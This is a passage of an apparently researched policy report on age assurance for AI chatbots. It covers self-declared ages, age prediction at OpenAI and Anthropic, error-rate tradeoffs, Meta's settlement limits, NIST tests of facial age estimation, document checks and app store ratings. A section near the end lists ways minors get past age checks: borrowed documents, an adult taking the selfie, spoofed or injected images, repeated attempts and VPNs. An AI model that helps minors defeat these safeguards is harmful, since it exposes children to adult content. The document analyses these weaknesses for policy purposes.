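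Many of these children may never have claimed to be adults. If an 11-year-old girl says she is 13 to open an account, her profile stays two years older than she is. It reaches 18 when she is 16, and any settings for teenagers that depend on the stated age stop applying. Ofcom used this reasoning to fill gaps in its data, since a fifth of the sample could not remember what age they had entered.

Children who overstate their age at sign-up can be treated as adults before they turn 18, but chatbots have not existed long enough for this to have had much effect. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and a child who claimed to be 13 in its first weeks would be recorded as 18 during 2027. From then on, such accounts will move into the adult version every year unless OpenAI's age prediction stops them. The minimum age of 13 is partly responsible for children leaving the teen mode early, because they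 add two or three years to their age to meet it and the company keeps calculating their age from the false birth date.

Ofcom's series has now ended. According to the official announcement, the release of *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* was cancelled because the method is "no longer feasible" under Britain's new child safety codes.

In Australia, eSafety surveyed 1,049 children aged 8 to 12 in September 2024 and compared their answers with what the companies said they were doing. Eighty per cent had used at least one of the eight services that year. This figure overstates the rule-breaking, because YouTube allows under-13s to have supervised accounts and anyone can watch it without an account. Excluding YouTube, 44% had used at least one of the services. Of the children who had used any of the eight, 36% had their own account, or about 29% of all those surveyed, though some of these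 may have been permitted YouTube accounts.

Every service that asked for a birth date relied on the user's word at sign-up. Reddit did not ask for one, and users who wanted to see mature content only had to confirm that they were over 18. Of the children with their own accounts, 10% said that a service had closed an account of theirs in the first nine months of 2024 because they were under age, while 80% had not had an account closed for that reason. eSafety noted that an eight-year-old who signs up as an 18-year-old misses the safer default settings that a truthful 13-year-old would get. On a chatbot with a teen mode, the youngest users can likewise end up with the fewest restrictions.

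### Parents who help

Parents often help their children get past the age question. In the Facebook study, 82% of parents whose 12-year-old had an account knew about it when the child signed up, and 76% had helped create it. Across the whole sample, 78% of parents could think of at least one reason that would make it acceptable for their child to break a minimum age rule.

Only 53% of parents thought Facebook had a minimum age, and 35% of those took it for a recommendation, so only about a third of parents understood the age limit as a requirement. boyd and colleagues blamed COPPA for much of this. They argued that the act leads companies to exclude children instead of seeking parents' consent, which leaves parents who think their child is ready with no honest way to say so. The study covers one website 15 years ago, and its figures come from parents, who may have claimed to know more about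 what their children were doing than they did.

Children also report that their parents often help them open accounts. In Australia, 77% of 8- to 12-year-olds with an account said they had help setting up at least one, mostly from a parent or carer, and 84% said their parents or carers knew they had one. In the British pilot, up to two-thirds of the under-13s with profiles had help from a parent or guardian, and up to half had set up at least one profile themselves.

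Parents today seem better informed than those of 2011, but only slightly better about what the minimum age is. According to Ofcom, 83% of British parents know that social media platforms have minimum ages, but only 32% could identify 13 as the usual one. A quarter said they would let their child use social media before the minimum age, and 62% said they would not. Yet 45% of 8- to 12-year-olds reported using TikTok and 52% WhatsApp, so some of the 62% must have made exceptions or have children who did not ask.

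Only 5% of children told Ofcom they had ever got round an age gate, yet 90% of 8- to 12-year-olds used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more. Permitted YouTube use and borrowed accounts explain part of the difference. Some children may also not count a false birth date as getting round an age gate, especially if an adult typed it.

In a different British survey, 13% of children had used a false birth date to get round age checks, the most common method, and 9% had used someone else's login. StartupNiti's *UK survey reveals children bypass age checks, parents often permit it* also reports that 17% of parents had actively helped a child get past a check and another 9% had allowed or ignored it. The article is a second-hand summary, so its exact figures deserve less weight than Ofcom's.

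When parents help children sign up for chatbots, the permission rule and the age question are less separate as safeguards than is usually assumed. If a parent opens a ChatGPT account for a child and enters 1990 as the birth year, the child has permission of a sort, but the company doesn't know to apply teen mode. The parent may believe they are only getting past a formality.

### Tests on sellers of e-cigarettes and alcohol

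Researchers can test online shops by placing orders and seeing what arrives. In *Electronic Cigarette Sales to Minors via the Internet*, Williams, Derrick and Ribisl (2015) had 11 American minors aged 14 to 17 try to buy e-cigarettes 98 times. Eighteen orders failed for reasons unrelated to age. Age checks stopped five of the other 80.

Alcohol sellers did somewhat better in an earlier study by Williams and Ribisl, *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors* (2012). Eight buyers aged 18 to 20, all under the American drinking age of 21, placed 100 orders. Forty-five arrived, and sellers or delivery companies rejected another 28 because of the buyer's age. For just over half of the orders that arrived, the seller had not tried to check the buyer's age when taking the order.

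The buyers in both studies were working for the researchers, so the results do not show how many teenagers would try this on their own. They do show what happens when a determined minor buys from a seller that does little to verify age. A chatbot company has even less protection than these shops because it delivers no parcel, so nobody can ask for identification at the door. A free chatbot doesn't need a payment card either.

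### The case for asking anyway

The evidence so far is mostly about children who get past the age question. The best argument for keeping the question is that it costs almost nothing, some children obey the age limit, it gives parents some information, and it places teenagers who answer truthfully in the right version of the product.

The evidence is most favourable for sorting. In Ofcom's 2024 data, 27% of 13- to 17-year-olds with a profile had an adult age on at least one service, and about 73% did not. Suppose chatbot users behaved the same way and, again, that teen mode lets through a quarter of the harmful outputs. With no detection and nobody staying away, an unchecked birth-date question would reduce these teenagers' exposure to 0.27 + (0.25 × 0.73), or about 45% of what it would have been without the question.

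That estimate is probably too generous, because it treats honest and dishonest teenagers as equally likely to run into harmful material. A 15-year-old who wants sexual roleplay has a good reason to claim to be 18, while one who wants help with chemistry does not. The ones who lie may therefore account for most of the exposure. The incentive to lie will also grow as teen modes become stricter and block more of what teenagers want. A truthful birth date can still protect a teenager who doesn't want to see adult material but might otherwise stumble on it, and the date is the only private information they have to give.

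The claim that an age clause deters children is harder to support. Excluding YouTube, 56% of the Australian 8- to 12-year-olds had used none of the services. The clause may partly explain this, but some parents may have refused anyway, and some children may have had no phone or no interest. Use of chatbots and use of search summaries rise similarly after age 12, which suggests that the clause has at most a modest effect on chatbot use.

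A stated minimum age informs only the parents who notice it and read it correctly, and it may mislead those who take 13 for a safety rating. The Facebook study found that parents were open to recommended age ratings, which would offer guidance without forcing anyone to lie. A firmer rule may also make children more secretive. After Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, eSafety reported that parents' awareness of their children's social media use had fallen in some groups, particularly for girls and 10- to 12-year-olds. However, that law goes far beyond a sentence in the terms of service, and awareness could have fallen for other reasons.

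An unchecked age question is cheap for the company and easy for adults, who can answer in seconds without showing a document or their face. Children face a less obvious drawback when a false answer gives them an adult's settings. Whether the question leaves them worse off depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A child who lies loses nothing if everyone would have received the adult version, but if the company would have given the restricted version to anyone whose age it did not know, the question lets her avoid those restrictions.

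The case for relying on the age question is weakest for children under 13. A ten-year-old can have her own ChatGPT account only if she or somebody else gave a false answer. In *Early days Early Insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety told platforms to recognise that self-declared age "alone isn't sufficient". A company that wants to find these children has to look for them after they sign up.

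## Finding under-age accounts after sign-up

A company can look for evidence that a user gave a false age in what they tell the chatbot and how they use it. Neither proves much by itself. Someone who types "I'm 13" may be a parent asking on a child's behalf or an adult writing a story, and many adults, like schoolchildren, ask about algebra on weekday afternoons. The company therefore has to combine many weak clues, decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts, and give adults a way to correct its mistakes.

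### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began predicting ages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics a user discusses. The company does not say how much weight each signal has.

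The stated age is a useful input for the model because most people who say they are 45 are adults. But the model is meant to catch people who lied about their age, and if it gives the stated age a lot of weight, a child who claims to be 45 becomes harder to catch.

Age predictions can change. When a new prediction moves an adult account into teen mode, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona. Users can see in their account settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18, but they can't edit their birth date there.

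OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. This spares adults from being repeatedly mistaken for teens, but it makes verification errors harder to correct. If a 16-year-old is verified as an adult, no later prediction will move the account back to teen mode.

### Detection at other companies

Anthropic disables suspected minors' accounts until the user passes a check with Yoti, but it reveals less about how it finds these accounts. It describes its evidence only as "indicators of minor activity", so outsiders can't tell whether it relies on what users say, how they behave or both. Some secrecy makes sense because a teenager who knew the signals could avoid them, but it also leaves an adult who is wrongly locked out of Claude with no way of knowing what caused the mistake.

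Google's and Meta's best-documented age-detection systems are for video and social media. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that Google began using AI in 2025 to tell adults from minors on YouTube by what they watch. On Instagram, Meta estimates age from posts about birthdays or school, the posts people like or linger on, their friends, and when they log in. An account that is inactive during school hours probably belongs to someone of school age. Meta's AI also examines photos for cues such as height and bone structure.

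A chatbot company has fewer of these clues. Most people use a chatbot alone, so the company can't infer their age from their friends' ages, and few of them post birthday photos there. But they may tell a chatbot things they would never post, such as worries about starting puberty.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it had built its own age model and would combine it with outside tools, including Persona. At the same time, it decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, which gave teenagers a much stronger reason to pose as adults.

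### A test of accounts registered as adult

Common Sense Media found in 2026 that ChatGPT accounts registered to adults never moved to teen mode in its tests. It used several accounts with a stated age of 19 but does not give the exact number. Over seven days, during and after school hours, the testers posed as young adolescents and sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission to go places. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, which parents may mistake for a sign that the teen protections are on. The age category in the account settings is a better guide.

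The testers' behaviour, like the accounts' short history, may have made detection harder, because adults working through a list of prompts may not use ChatGPT the way a 13-year-old does. Age prediction may also not have been running on these accounts at all. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI which accounts age prediction applies to and how quickly the protections should start.

The result is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy. In January the company said it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. An account with a week of middle-school chats, whose user says she is 13, seems clearly to qualify for that default.

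OpenAI disputed the assessment in general terms, saying that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The company is not known to have responded specifically to the finding about adult-registered accounts, although Common Sense Media sent it a draft for factual review. The published assessment includes OpenAI's objection to a test of alerts to parents, but no objection to this finding.

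### The available error rates

OpenAI is not known to have published error rates for its age prediction. The one figure in circulation comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeat this figure. OpenAI told the newspaper that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

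The newspaper was reporting on OpenAI's plan to allow erotic chats for adults, where mistaking a minor for an adult would be especially serious. ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week, so a 12% error rate would mean treating about 12 million minors as adults.

If the 12% miss rate covers all minors, it understates how often the system misses those who lied about their age, the group age prediction is supposed to find. Minors who gave their true age are easy to classify because the stated age is one of the signals. For example, if half of all minors tell the truth and the system classifies all of them correctly, an overall miss rate of 12% means that it misses 24% of those who lied.

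Common Sense Media's result would be surprising even at that higher rate. If each account had an independent 24% chance of escaping detection, all four would escape only about once in 300 tries. The accounts were not independent, since the testers used similar personas and topics on all of them. But the gap is large enough to suggest that detection takes longer than a week, that the test accounts differed from real children's accounts in some important way, or that the system catches far fewer of the minors who lie than the 12% figure implies.

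There is even less evidence on false blocks. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults in teen mode during the rollout, and that they were worried about how getting out would affect their privacy. Complaints like these show that false blocks happen but not how often.

A company can learn about false blocks more easily than false passes. Adults it wrongly flags may complain or appeal, but a 14-year-old who likes the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. To measure false passes, the company needs a sample of users whose real ages it has confirmed in some other way.

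### How the two errors trade off

A system can classify the great majority of adults correctly and still wrongly flag many of them. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its system catches 88% of the minors, in line with the reported 12% error rate, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, a figure chosen only for this example.

| | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
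|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 (false passes) | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 (false blocks) | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All accounts | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

About a third of the flagged accounts (45,000 of 133,000) belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many wrongly flagged accounts.

More generally, let *p* be the share of accounts that belong to minors, *s* the share of minors whom the system catches and *f* the share of adults whom it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged accounts that belong to adults is then

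(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*].

This proportion rises as minors become rarer. Suppose they hold only 2% of accounts, as might happen on a service that turns away everyone who admits to being under 18. With the same *s* and *f*, adults would make up about 74% of the flagged accounts. This is a particular problem for a service like Claude, which disables the accounts it flags.

Such a system typically scores each account on how likely it is to belong to a minor, and the company can change the balance between the two errors by choosing the score at which it acts. The next table shows how the results might change with the threshold. The rates are again illustrative, with 10% of accounts belonging to minors.

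| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults flagged | False passes | False blocks | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 59% |
| Middle | 88% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one catches 7,000 more minors but wrongly flags 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs a better model or more information about its users.

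The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If an account has a probability *q* of belonging to a minor, and a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, flagging does less expected harm whenever 9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so the company should flag every account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. That ratio may be reasonable for ChatGPT, where a false block does an adult little harm, but it is harder to justify on Claude, where the adult loses access. A company's commercial interests may also favour a high threshold, because annoyed adults can cancel their subscriptions, while the harm from a false pass falls mainly on the child.

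### The accuracy targets in Meta's settlement

Meta accepted numerical limits on false passes in August 2026, when it settled claims by 51 attorneys general that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta denies the allegations. A federal judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment, which the court can enforce. No company is known to have accepted similar limits for a chatbot, but better age detection on Instagram and Facebook could also affect Meta AI if Meta uses the same age classification there.

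The settlement uses the term "false positive" for what is here a false pass. Its rate is the share of actual 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta takes for adults. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* gives the maximum rates:

| Method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially available methods, within a year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own methods, year one | 7% | 14% |
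| Meta's own methods, year two | 5% | 10% |

Separate limits make sense because a 17-year-old is harder to tell from an adult than a 13-year-old is, and a single average could hide poor results for the younger group. The 12% reported for OpenAI would exceed Meta's second-year limits for both age groups, though OpenAI may have measured it differently.

These limits apply only to false passes, so Meta could meet them partly by lowering its threshold and flagging more adults. They also exclude minors who get around an age check. A 15-year-old who gets her older brother to take the selfie would presumably not count as an error, even though she too would pass as an adult.

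New York's rules for social media are stricter in two ways. They count inconclusive results as errors and require platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy, according to IAPP's *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens*. A Utah law, which a court has blocked during a legal challenge, would require 95% accuracy overall. An overall figure can mislead if it covers all users, because a system that flags nobody is 95% accurate when only 5% of users are minors.

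Each year, an accredited outside tester must check every method Meta uses. Under the settlement, Meta is presumed to comply if it uses a commercial method with current certification and meets the operating conditions. The presumption doesn't apply to Meta's own methods, which partly offsets their looser limits.

An independent auditor also has access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, except for legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general. The public will receive summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor's work ends 120 days after the fifth final report. If those reports are annual, that will be about halfway through the ten years.

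For children under 13, the settlement sets out a process instead of fixed limits. Meta has a year to build and test a prototype model that predicts which users are under 13. Meta must use its best efforts to match the lowest false positive rate of any qualifying commercial method. It then sets its own targets for finding and acting on these accounts in the second and third years, and explains any shortfall to the auditor. When Meta removes a child under 13, it will also check the ages of the child's friends, according to ABC News.

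Meta must certify each year how many under-13 accounts it has acted on, and the auditor must confirm the number. This count alone is a weak measure of success, because it can rise when more children join as well as when detection improves.

The settlement also reduces Meta's legal risk under COPPA when it looks for users under 13. The attorneys general gave up their COPPA claims over data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes these users. Meta's duty to build the model depends on that concession and on the FTC's policy statement about age checks remaining in effect. The concession does not bind the FTC or protect other companies that build similar systems.

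## Checking age with a face or a document

ChatGPT and Claude offer face and document checks to adults wrongly flagged as minors. Correctly flagged minors can take the same checks, so the checks' error rate affects how many of them get back into the adult version.

### How facial age estimation works

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, describes a process with four steps:

1. The user takes a selfie or a short video with a phone or webcam, and software finds the face in the picture.
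2. A *liveness* test looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, as opposed to a printed photo or a replayed video.
3. A neural network, which its developer has trained on photos of people of known age, turns the image into an estimate such as 22.4 years.
4. The service compares the estimate with a threshold. It then accepts the user or asks for other evidence.

The age estimate in step 3 needs only one image, which the company can delete afterwards. This differs from face recognition, which compares two images to find out whether they show the same person.

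Age estimates for the same person vary from one picture to the next. The American standards agency NIST ran age estimation software on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose every day since 2000. The estimates fluctuated from day to day, and most of the algorithms overestimated his age by several years.

### Why the threshold is higher than the legal age

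If an adults-only service set its threshold at 18, many 17-year-olds would pass, because a small error in the age estimate would make them appear old enough. Services therefore often set a higher *challenge age* and ask anyone who appears younger than that for stronger evidence. When the legal age is 18, the challenge age is usually 25. British shops use the same rule when they ask customers who look under 25 for identification.

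Suppose, purely for illustration, that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average error is then about 2.4 years. The probability that someone of age *a* passes a threshold *T* is

1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/3),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a 17-year-old and a threshold of 18, the gap is a third of a standard deviation, and the probability of passing is about 37%.

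| True age | Pass at threshold 18 | Pass at threshold 21 | Pass at threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 cuts the 17-year-old's chance of passing to about 0.4%. But a 20-year-old then fails about 95% of the time and needs another method, usually a document. The face check mainly spares people in their thirties and older from showing a document, which helps a chatbot with many student users less than a shop with older customers. The help pages for ChatGPT and Claude do not list the thresholds their age-checking companies use.

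A minimum age of 13 is much harder to enforce with facial age estimation. Even if the estimates' error at that age had a standard deviation of only 2 years, a 12-year-old would pass a threshold of 13 about 31% of the time. Reducing that to 2% would require a threshold of 16, which most 13- to 15-year-olds would fail, and many of them have no identity document to use instead. According to Rijo, Ofcom considers current techniques reasonably good at telling adults from minors but thinks far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

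### Accuracy in NIST's tests

NIST runs the main independent test of facial age estimation. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration interviews. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NIST has updated repeatedly. The August 2025 version covers 33 algorithms, including three from Yoti, which checks ages for Claude. Persona, which checks ages for ChatGPT, is not among the developers listed.

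Facial age estimation has improved since NIST first tested it in 2014. On the same set of visa photos, the best average error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in the first new round of tests. Errors are lower still on sharper photos. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* gives an average error of 1.71 years for Yoti's newer algorithm in early 2026. That figure is for white men aged 18 to 30 in relatively high-resolution police photos, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the algorithm would be for a 16-year-old girl using a cheap webcam.

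For an age check, the average error matters less than how many minors look old enough to pass. The next table shows how often each of four algorithms judged minors in the immigration interview photos to be 25 or older. NIST averaged the rates over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Developer (algorithm) | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (idemia-002) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
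| Regula (regula-000) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Yoti (yoti-003) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (hzailu-001) | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

Even the best of these rates for 17-year-olds is several times the 0.4% in the illustrative example. This is partly because most 17-year-olds are some months past their birthday. Real errors also don't follow a normal distribution exactly, and an algorithm may consistently overestimate the ages of certain groups. The choice of supplier matters a great deal, since more than half of 17-year-olds would get past the weakest algorithm in the table.

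Raising the challenge age to 28 reduces the share of 17-year-olds who pass Yoti's algorithm from 6.7% to 1.9%, but increases the share of adults who have to prove their age another way from about 9% to 15%. NIST's figures for adults give every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so a service with younger adult users would have to ask a larger share of them for other proof.

NIST's report also combines the results for minors into a single score, which warrants caution. The weights described in the text emphasise 17-year-olds, because they are the most likely to try to get past a check, but the published scores match a calculation that gives 14-year-olds the most weight. For Yoti's algorithm and a challenge age of 25, the published score is 1.6%, while the described weights would give about 5%.

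More recent scores may not be comparable with these. The lowest false pass rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, for an algorithm from Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The best published score in August 2025 was 0.3%. The technology probably didn't get worse, and a change in how NIST averages the results seems a better explanation.

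No single algorithm is best either. According to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 in one 2025 update, but 17-year-olds passed its check at an age threshold of 25 more than three times as often as they passed Idemia's. In September 2026, rankings still varied with age weighting, demographics, image resolution and threshold, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

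### Differences by sex and region of birth

Most of the algorithms wrongly pass girls more often than boys. With Yoti's algorithm and a challenge age of 25, 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia were wrongly passed, compared with 2% of boys. The rates were 11% and about 1% for those born in East Africa, and 5% and under 1% for those born in Eastern Europe. The samples for some groups are small. The rate for East African girls has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the gap between girls and boys is much larger than that.

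NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Among 17-year-old boys, false passes were usually rarest for those born in Eastern Europe. The most extreme gap came from an older algorithm by Neurotechnology, which classified 84% of West African boys as 25 or over but only 6% of Eastern European boys. The company's next version reduced the West African rate to 10%, but the East Asian rate stayed at about 37%.

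These differences mean that the same threshold protects some minors less than others. More minors get the adult version in groups whose ages an algorithm overestimates, and more adults have to produce a document in groups whose ages it underestimates. According to Biometric Update, the newest algorithms in the May 2026 results had smaller gaps between groups.

### What NIST does not test

In most of NIST's photos, an official had arranged the camera or told the person where to look. Photos taken at home are less controlled, and age estimates are less accurate when the picture is poor. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's algorithm was off by an average of 2.4 years on police photos but 4.3 years on webcam images from border crossings. Glasses also affected many algorithms' estimates.

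NIST's age test excludes disguises, cosmetics and attempts to fool the camera, so it measures the estimate and the threshold but not the liveness test. It also excludes repeated attempts, which could matter a lot because estimates vary between pictures. If a 17-year-old had a 6.7% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 29% chance of at least one pass. The real increase is probably smaller, since a teenager who looks young will tend to look young in every picture. Still, NIST's rates may not apply to a service that allows unlimited attempts.

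### The Australian trial

Australia's government commissioned a broader test before its age limit for social media took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-checking products, ran the trial. It assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The technologies included document checks, facial age estimation and estimates based on hand movements.

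The final report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), concluded that age assurance "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively". Its volume on estimation, *Part D*, was more qualified, finding that accuracy varied in poor conditions and that the under-representation of Indigenous people remained a challenge for vendors. The age most relevant to chatbots that admit teenagers is 13, and the trial acknowledged problems at that threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*.

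An early accuracy figure from the trial is hard to reconcile with NIST's results. *Australia's Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable but Flags Privacy and Accuracy Risks*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that face-scanning tools were accurate to within 18 months in 85% of cases. If the errors were normally distributed, the average error would be about 10 months, less than half that of the best algorithms on NIST's photos of young adults. The trial may have tested younger people or used better photos. The figure is weak evidence without those details and with only a second-hand source.

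Critics objected to the trial's claims and to how it was run. Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban for under-16s* reported that the preliminary findings of June 2025 contained no data on accuracy. Early coverage described the tools as free of demographic bias. The Guardian later analysed the trial's data and questioned its statement on bias, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Tony Allen, who led the trial, welcomed the analysis and said the team had released the data to encourage such work. An eSafety spokesperson said the tools needed continued retraining, particularly for ages 13 to 15 and for Australia's range of ethnicities.

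The Free Speech Union, an Australian advocacy group, criticised the review process. It says that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer and that some members resigned in protest, including John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia. These objections are a reason to trust the published data more than the report's confident summary, though they don't show that the results are wrong. The trial's main conclusion, that working products exist, also doesn't establish how many teenagers would get past them on a particular chatbot.

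### How document verification works

A document check replaces the estimate with a recorded birth date:

1. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card. Some services can also read the chip in a passport with a phone.
2. Software checks whether the document looks genuine and is still valid. It may examine the layout and security features, and compare the printed details with the machine-readable lines. A passport chip gives stronger evidence because the issuing country has digitally signed its contents.
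3. The user takes a live selfie, and face recognition software compares it with the photo on the document.
4. The age-checking company works out the user's age and sends the service a result.

Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail from Yoti, while OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona. Neither company receives the document itself.

Persona may ask ChatGPT users for a document, a selfie or both, depending on the country, so the evidence of age is stronger for some users than for others.

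In 2024, NIST's early results suggested that facial age estimation with a suitable threshold could be as effective as checking the birth date on a document, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*. That may be true for keeping minors out, if the threshold is high enough, but it can't be true for letting young adults in. A document lets someone in on their 18th birthday, whereas a face check with a threshold of 25 would turn most 18-year-olds away.

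### Cards, phone records and identity apps

Other checks rely on an organisation that already knows the person's age. In Britain, only adults can get a credit card, so a valid card suggests that an adult is involved. A debit card is much weaker evidence, because children can have one. A mobile operator can confirm whether its records link a phone number to an adult, though a parent may hold the contract for a child's phone.

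With a digital identity app, the user proves their age once, and the app can then confirm to other services that they are over 18 without sharing their name or birth date. This confirmation is only as reliable as the original age check and the lock on the phone.

### How the checks fail

Many failures involve a real adult. A teenager may borrow a parent's passport or an older sister's driving licence. Matching the document to a selfie should catch most of these attempts, but the software has to allow for changes in appearance since the photo was taken, and close relatives can look alike. If the adult agrees to take the selfie too, the minor can get the account even when the technology works correctly. Parents often help children sign up, so some would probably help with this too. An adult can also pass the check honestly and later share the account with a minor.

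Someone may also fool a check with an altered document or a picture or video of another person's face. In an *injection attack*, software feeds false images into the check in place of the camera's own. Vendors in the Australian trial were working on defences against spoofing and injection, but better image generators make convincing fakes easier to produce, so those defences may work less well now than they did in a 2025 test. Users can also avoid a check that applies only in certain countries by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else.

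The check therefore weakens whatever detection system comes before it. In the earlier example, a company flags 88% of minors. If all the flagged minors were 17 and each tried a face check once, with the 6.7% pass rate that NIST measured for Yoti's algorithm, the share of minors still identified would fall to 82%. If one in ten of those who failed then got an adult to take the check for them, the share would fall to about 74%.

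## App store ratings and age signals from the device

Most people who use a chatbot on a phone download it from Apple's App Store or Google Play. Both stores show an age rating for each app, and both companies can now pass the user's age range to the app. These tools could catch some of the children who give a false birth date at sign-up and never raise suspicion later.

### How an app gets its rating

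The developer largely rates its own app. On the App Store, it answers a questionnaire about what the app contains and how often, and Apple converts the answers into one of five ratings. These are the parts of Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* that matter most for chatbots:

| Rating | Content that can lead to it |
|---|---|
| 4+ | Messaging and chat, with no objectionable material |
| 9+ | Health and wellness topics; infrequent suggestive themes |
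| 13+ | Infrequent sexual content, realistic violence or medical information |
| 16+ | Frequent suggestive themes; unrestricted web access |
| 18+ | Frequent sexual content; a virtual companion that engages in sexual or romantic exchanges |

Apple told developers to take AI assistants and chatbot functions into account when answering its age-rating questionnaire, according to 9to5Mac. It also said it would block updates to any app whose developer had not completed the latest version by 31 January 2026.

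The questionnaire suits games better than chatbots. A game's developer knows what scenes the game contains, but how often a chatbot produces sexual text depends on what the user asks for. Changing the answer from "infrequent" to "frequent" raises an app's rating from 13+ to 18+. The questionnaire also has no category for encouraging self-harm or for emotional dependence. Dieting advice counts as a wellness topic, which leads only to a 9+ rating.

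Google Play uses a similar questionnaire, but outside bodies in the International Age Rating Coalition issue the ratings. In the United States, a T for Teen rating means the content is generally suitable for ages 13 and up. Google's *Content Ratings* says the company may remove or suspend an app whose developer misrepresents its content. The rating does not take consumer agreements into account, so a company can set a minimum age of 18 in its terms and still have an app rated for younger children.

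European users of Google Play may also see a "parental guidance recommended" label, meant for apps without fixed content, such as streaming portals. This label would be more accurate for a chatbot than an age rating, but parents can't tell from it which ages the app suits.

### What a rating does

An app's rating can block a download if a parent has turned on the right controls. According to Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025), parents can stop an iPhone from downloading apps above a rating they choose, or approve each download themselves. Google Play has similar filters and, according to Google, treats unrated apps as high-maturity. A ten-year-old whose iPhone allows apps only up to 9+ can't install a chatbot app rated 13+, but she can still open the chatbot's website unless her parents have restricted that too.

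With the controls off, a 13+ rating informs users but doesn't stop them from downloading the app. In Brazil, Singapore and Australia, Apple checks that users are adults before they download an app rated 18+, according to Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API*. This check doesn't apply to chatbots rated 13+.

Google requires dating and real-money gambling apps to block minors, and in July 2026 Google Play announced new age restrictions for anonymous and random chat apps. The announcement did not mention AI chatbots. Google's AI-generated content policy covers them, but it concerns material that the store prohibits for everyone. A chatbot company that admits only adults could choose to use Restrict Minor Access, a Google tool that controls who can find an app in the store.

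### Store ratings and the companies' minimum ages

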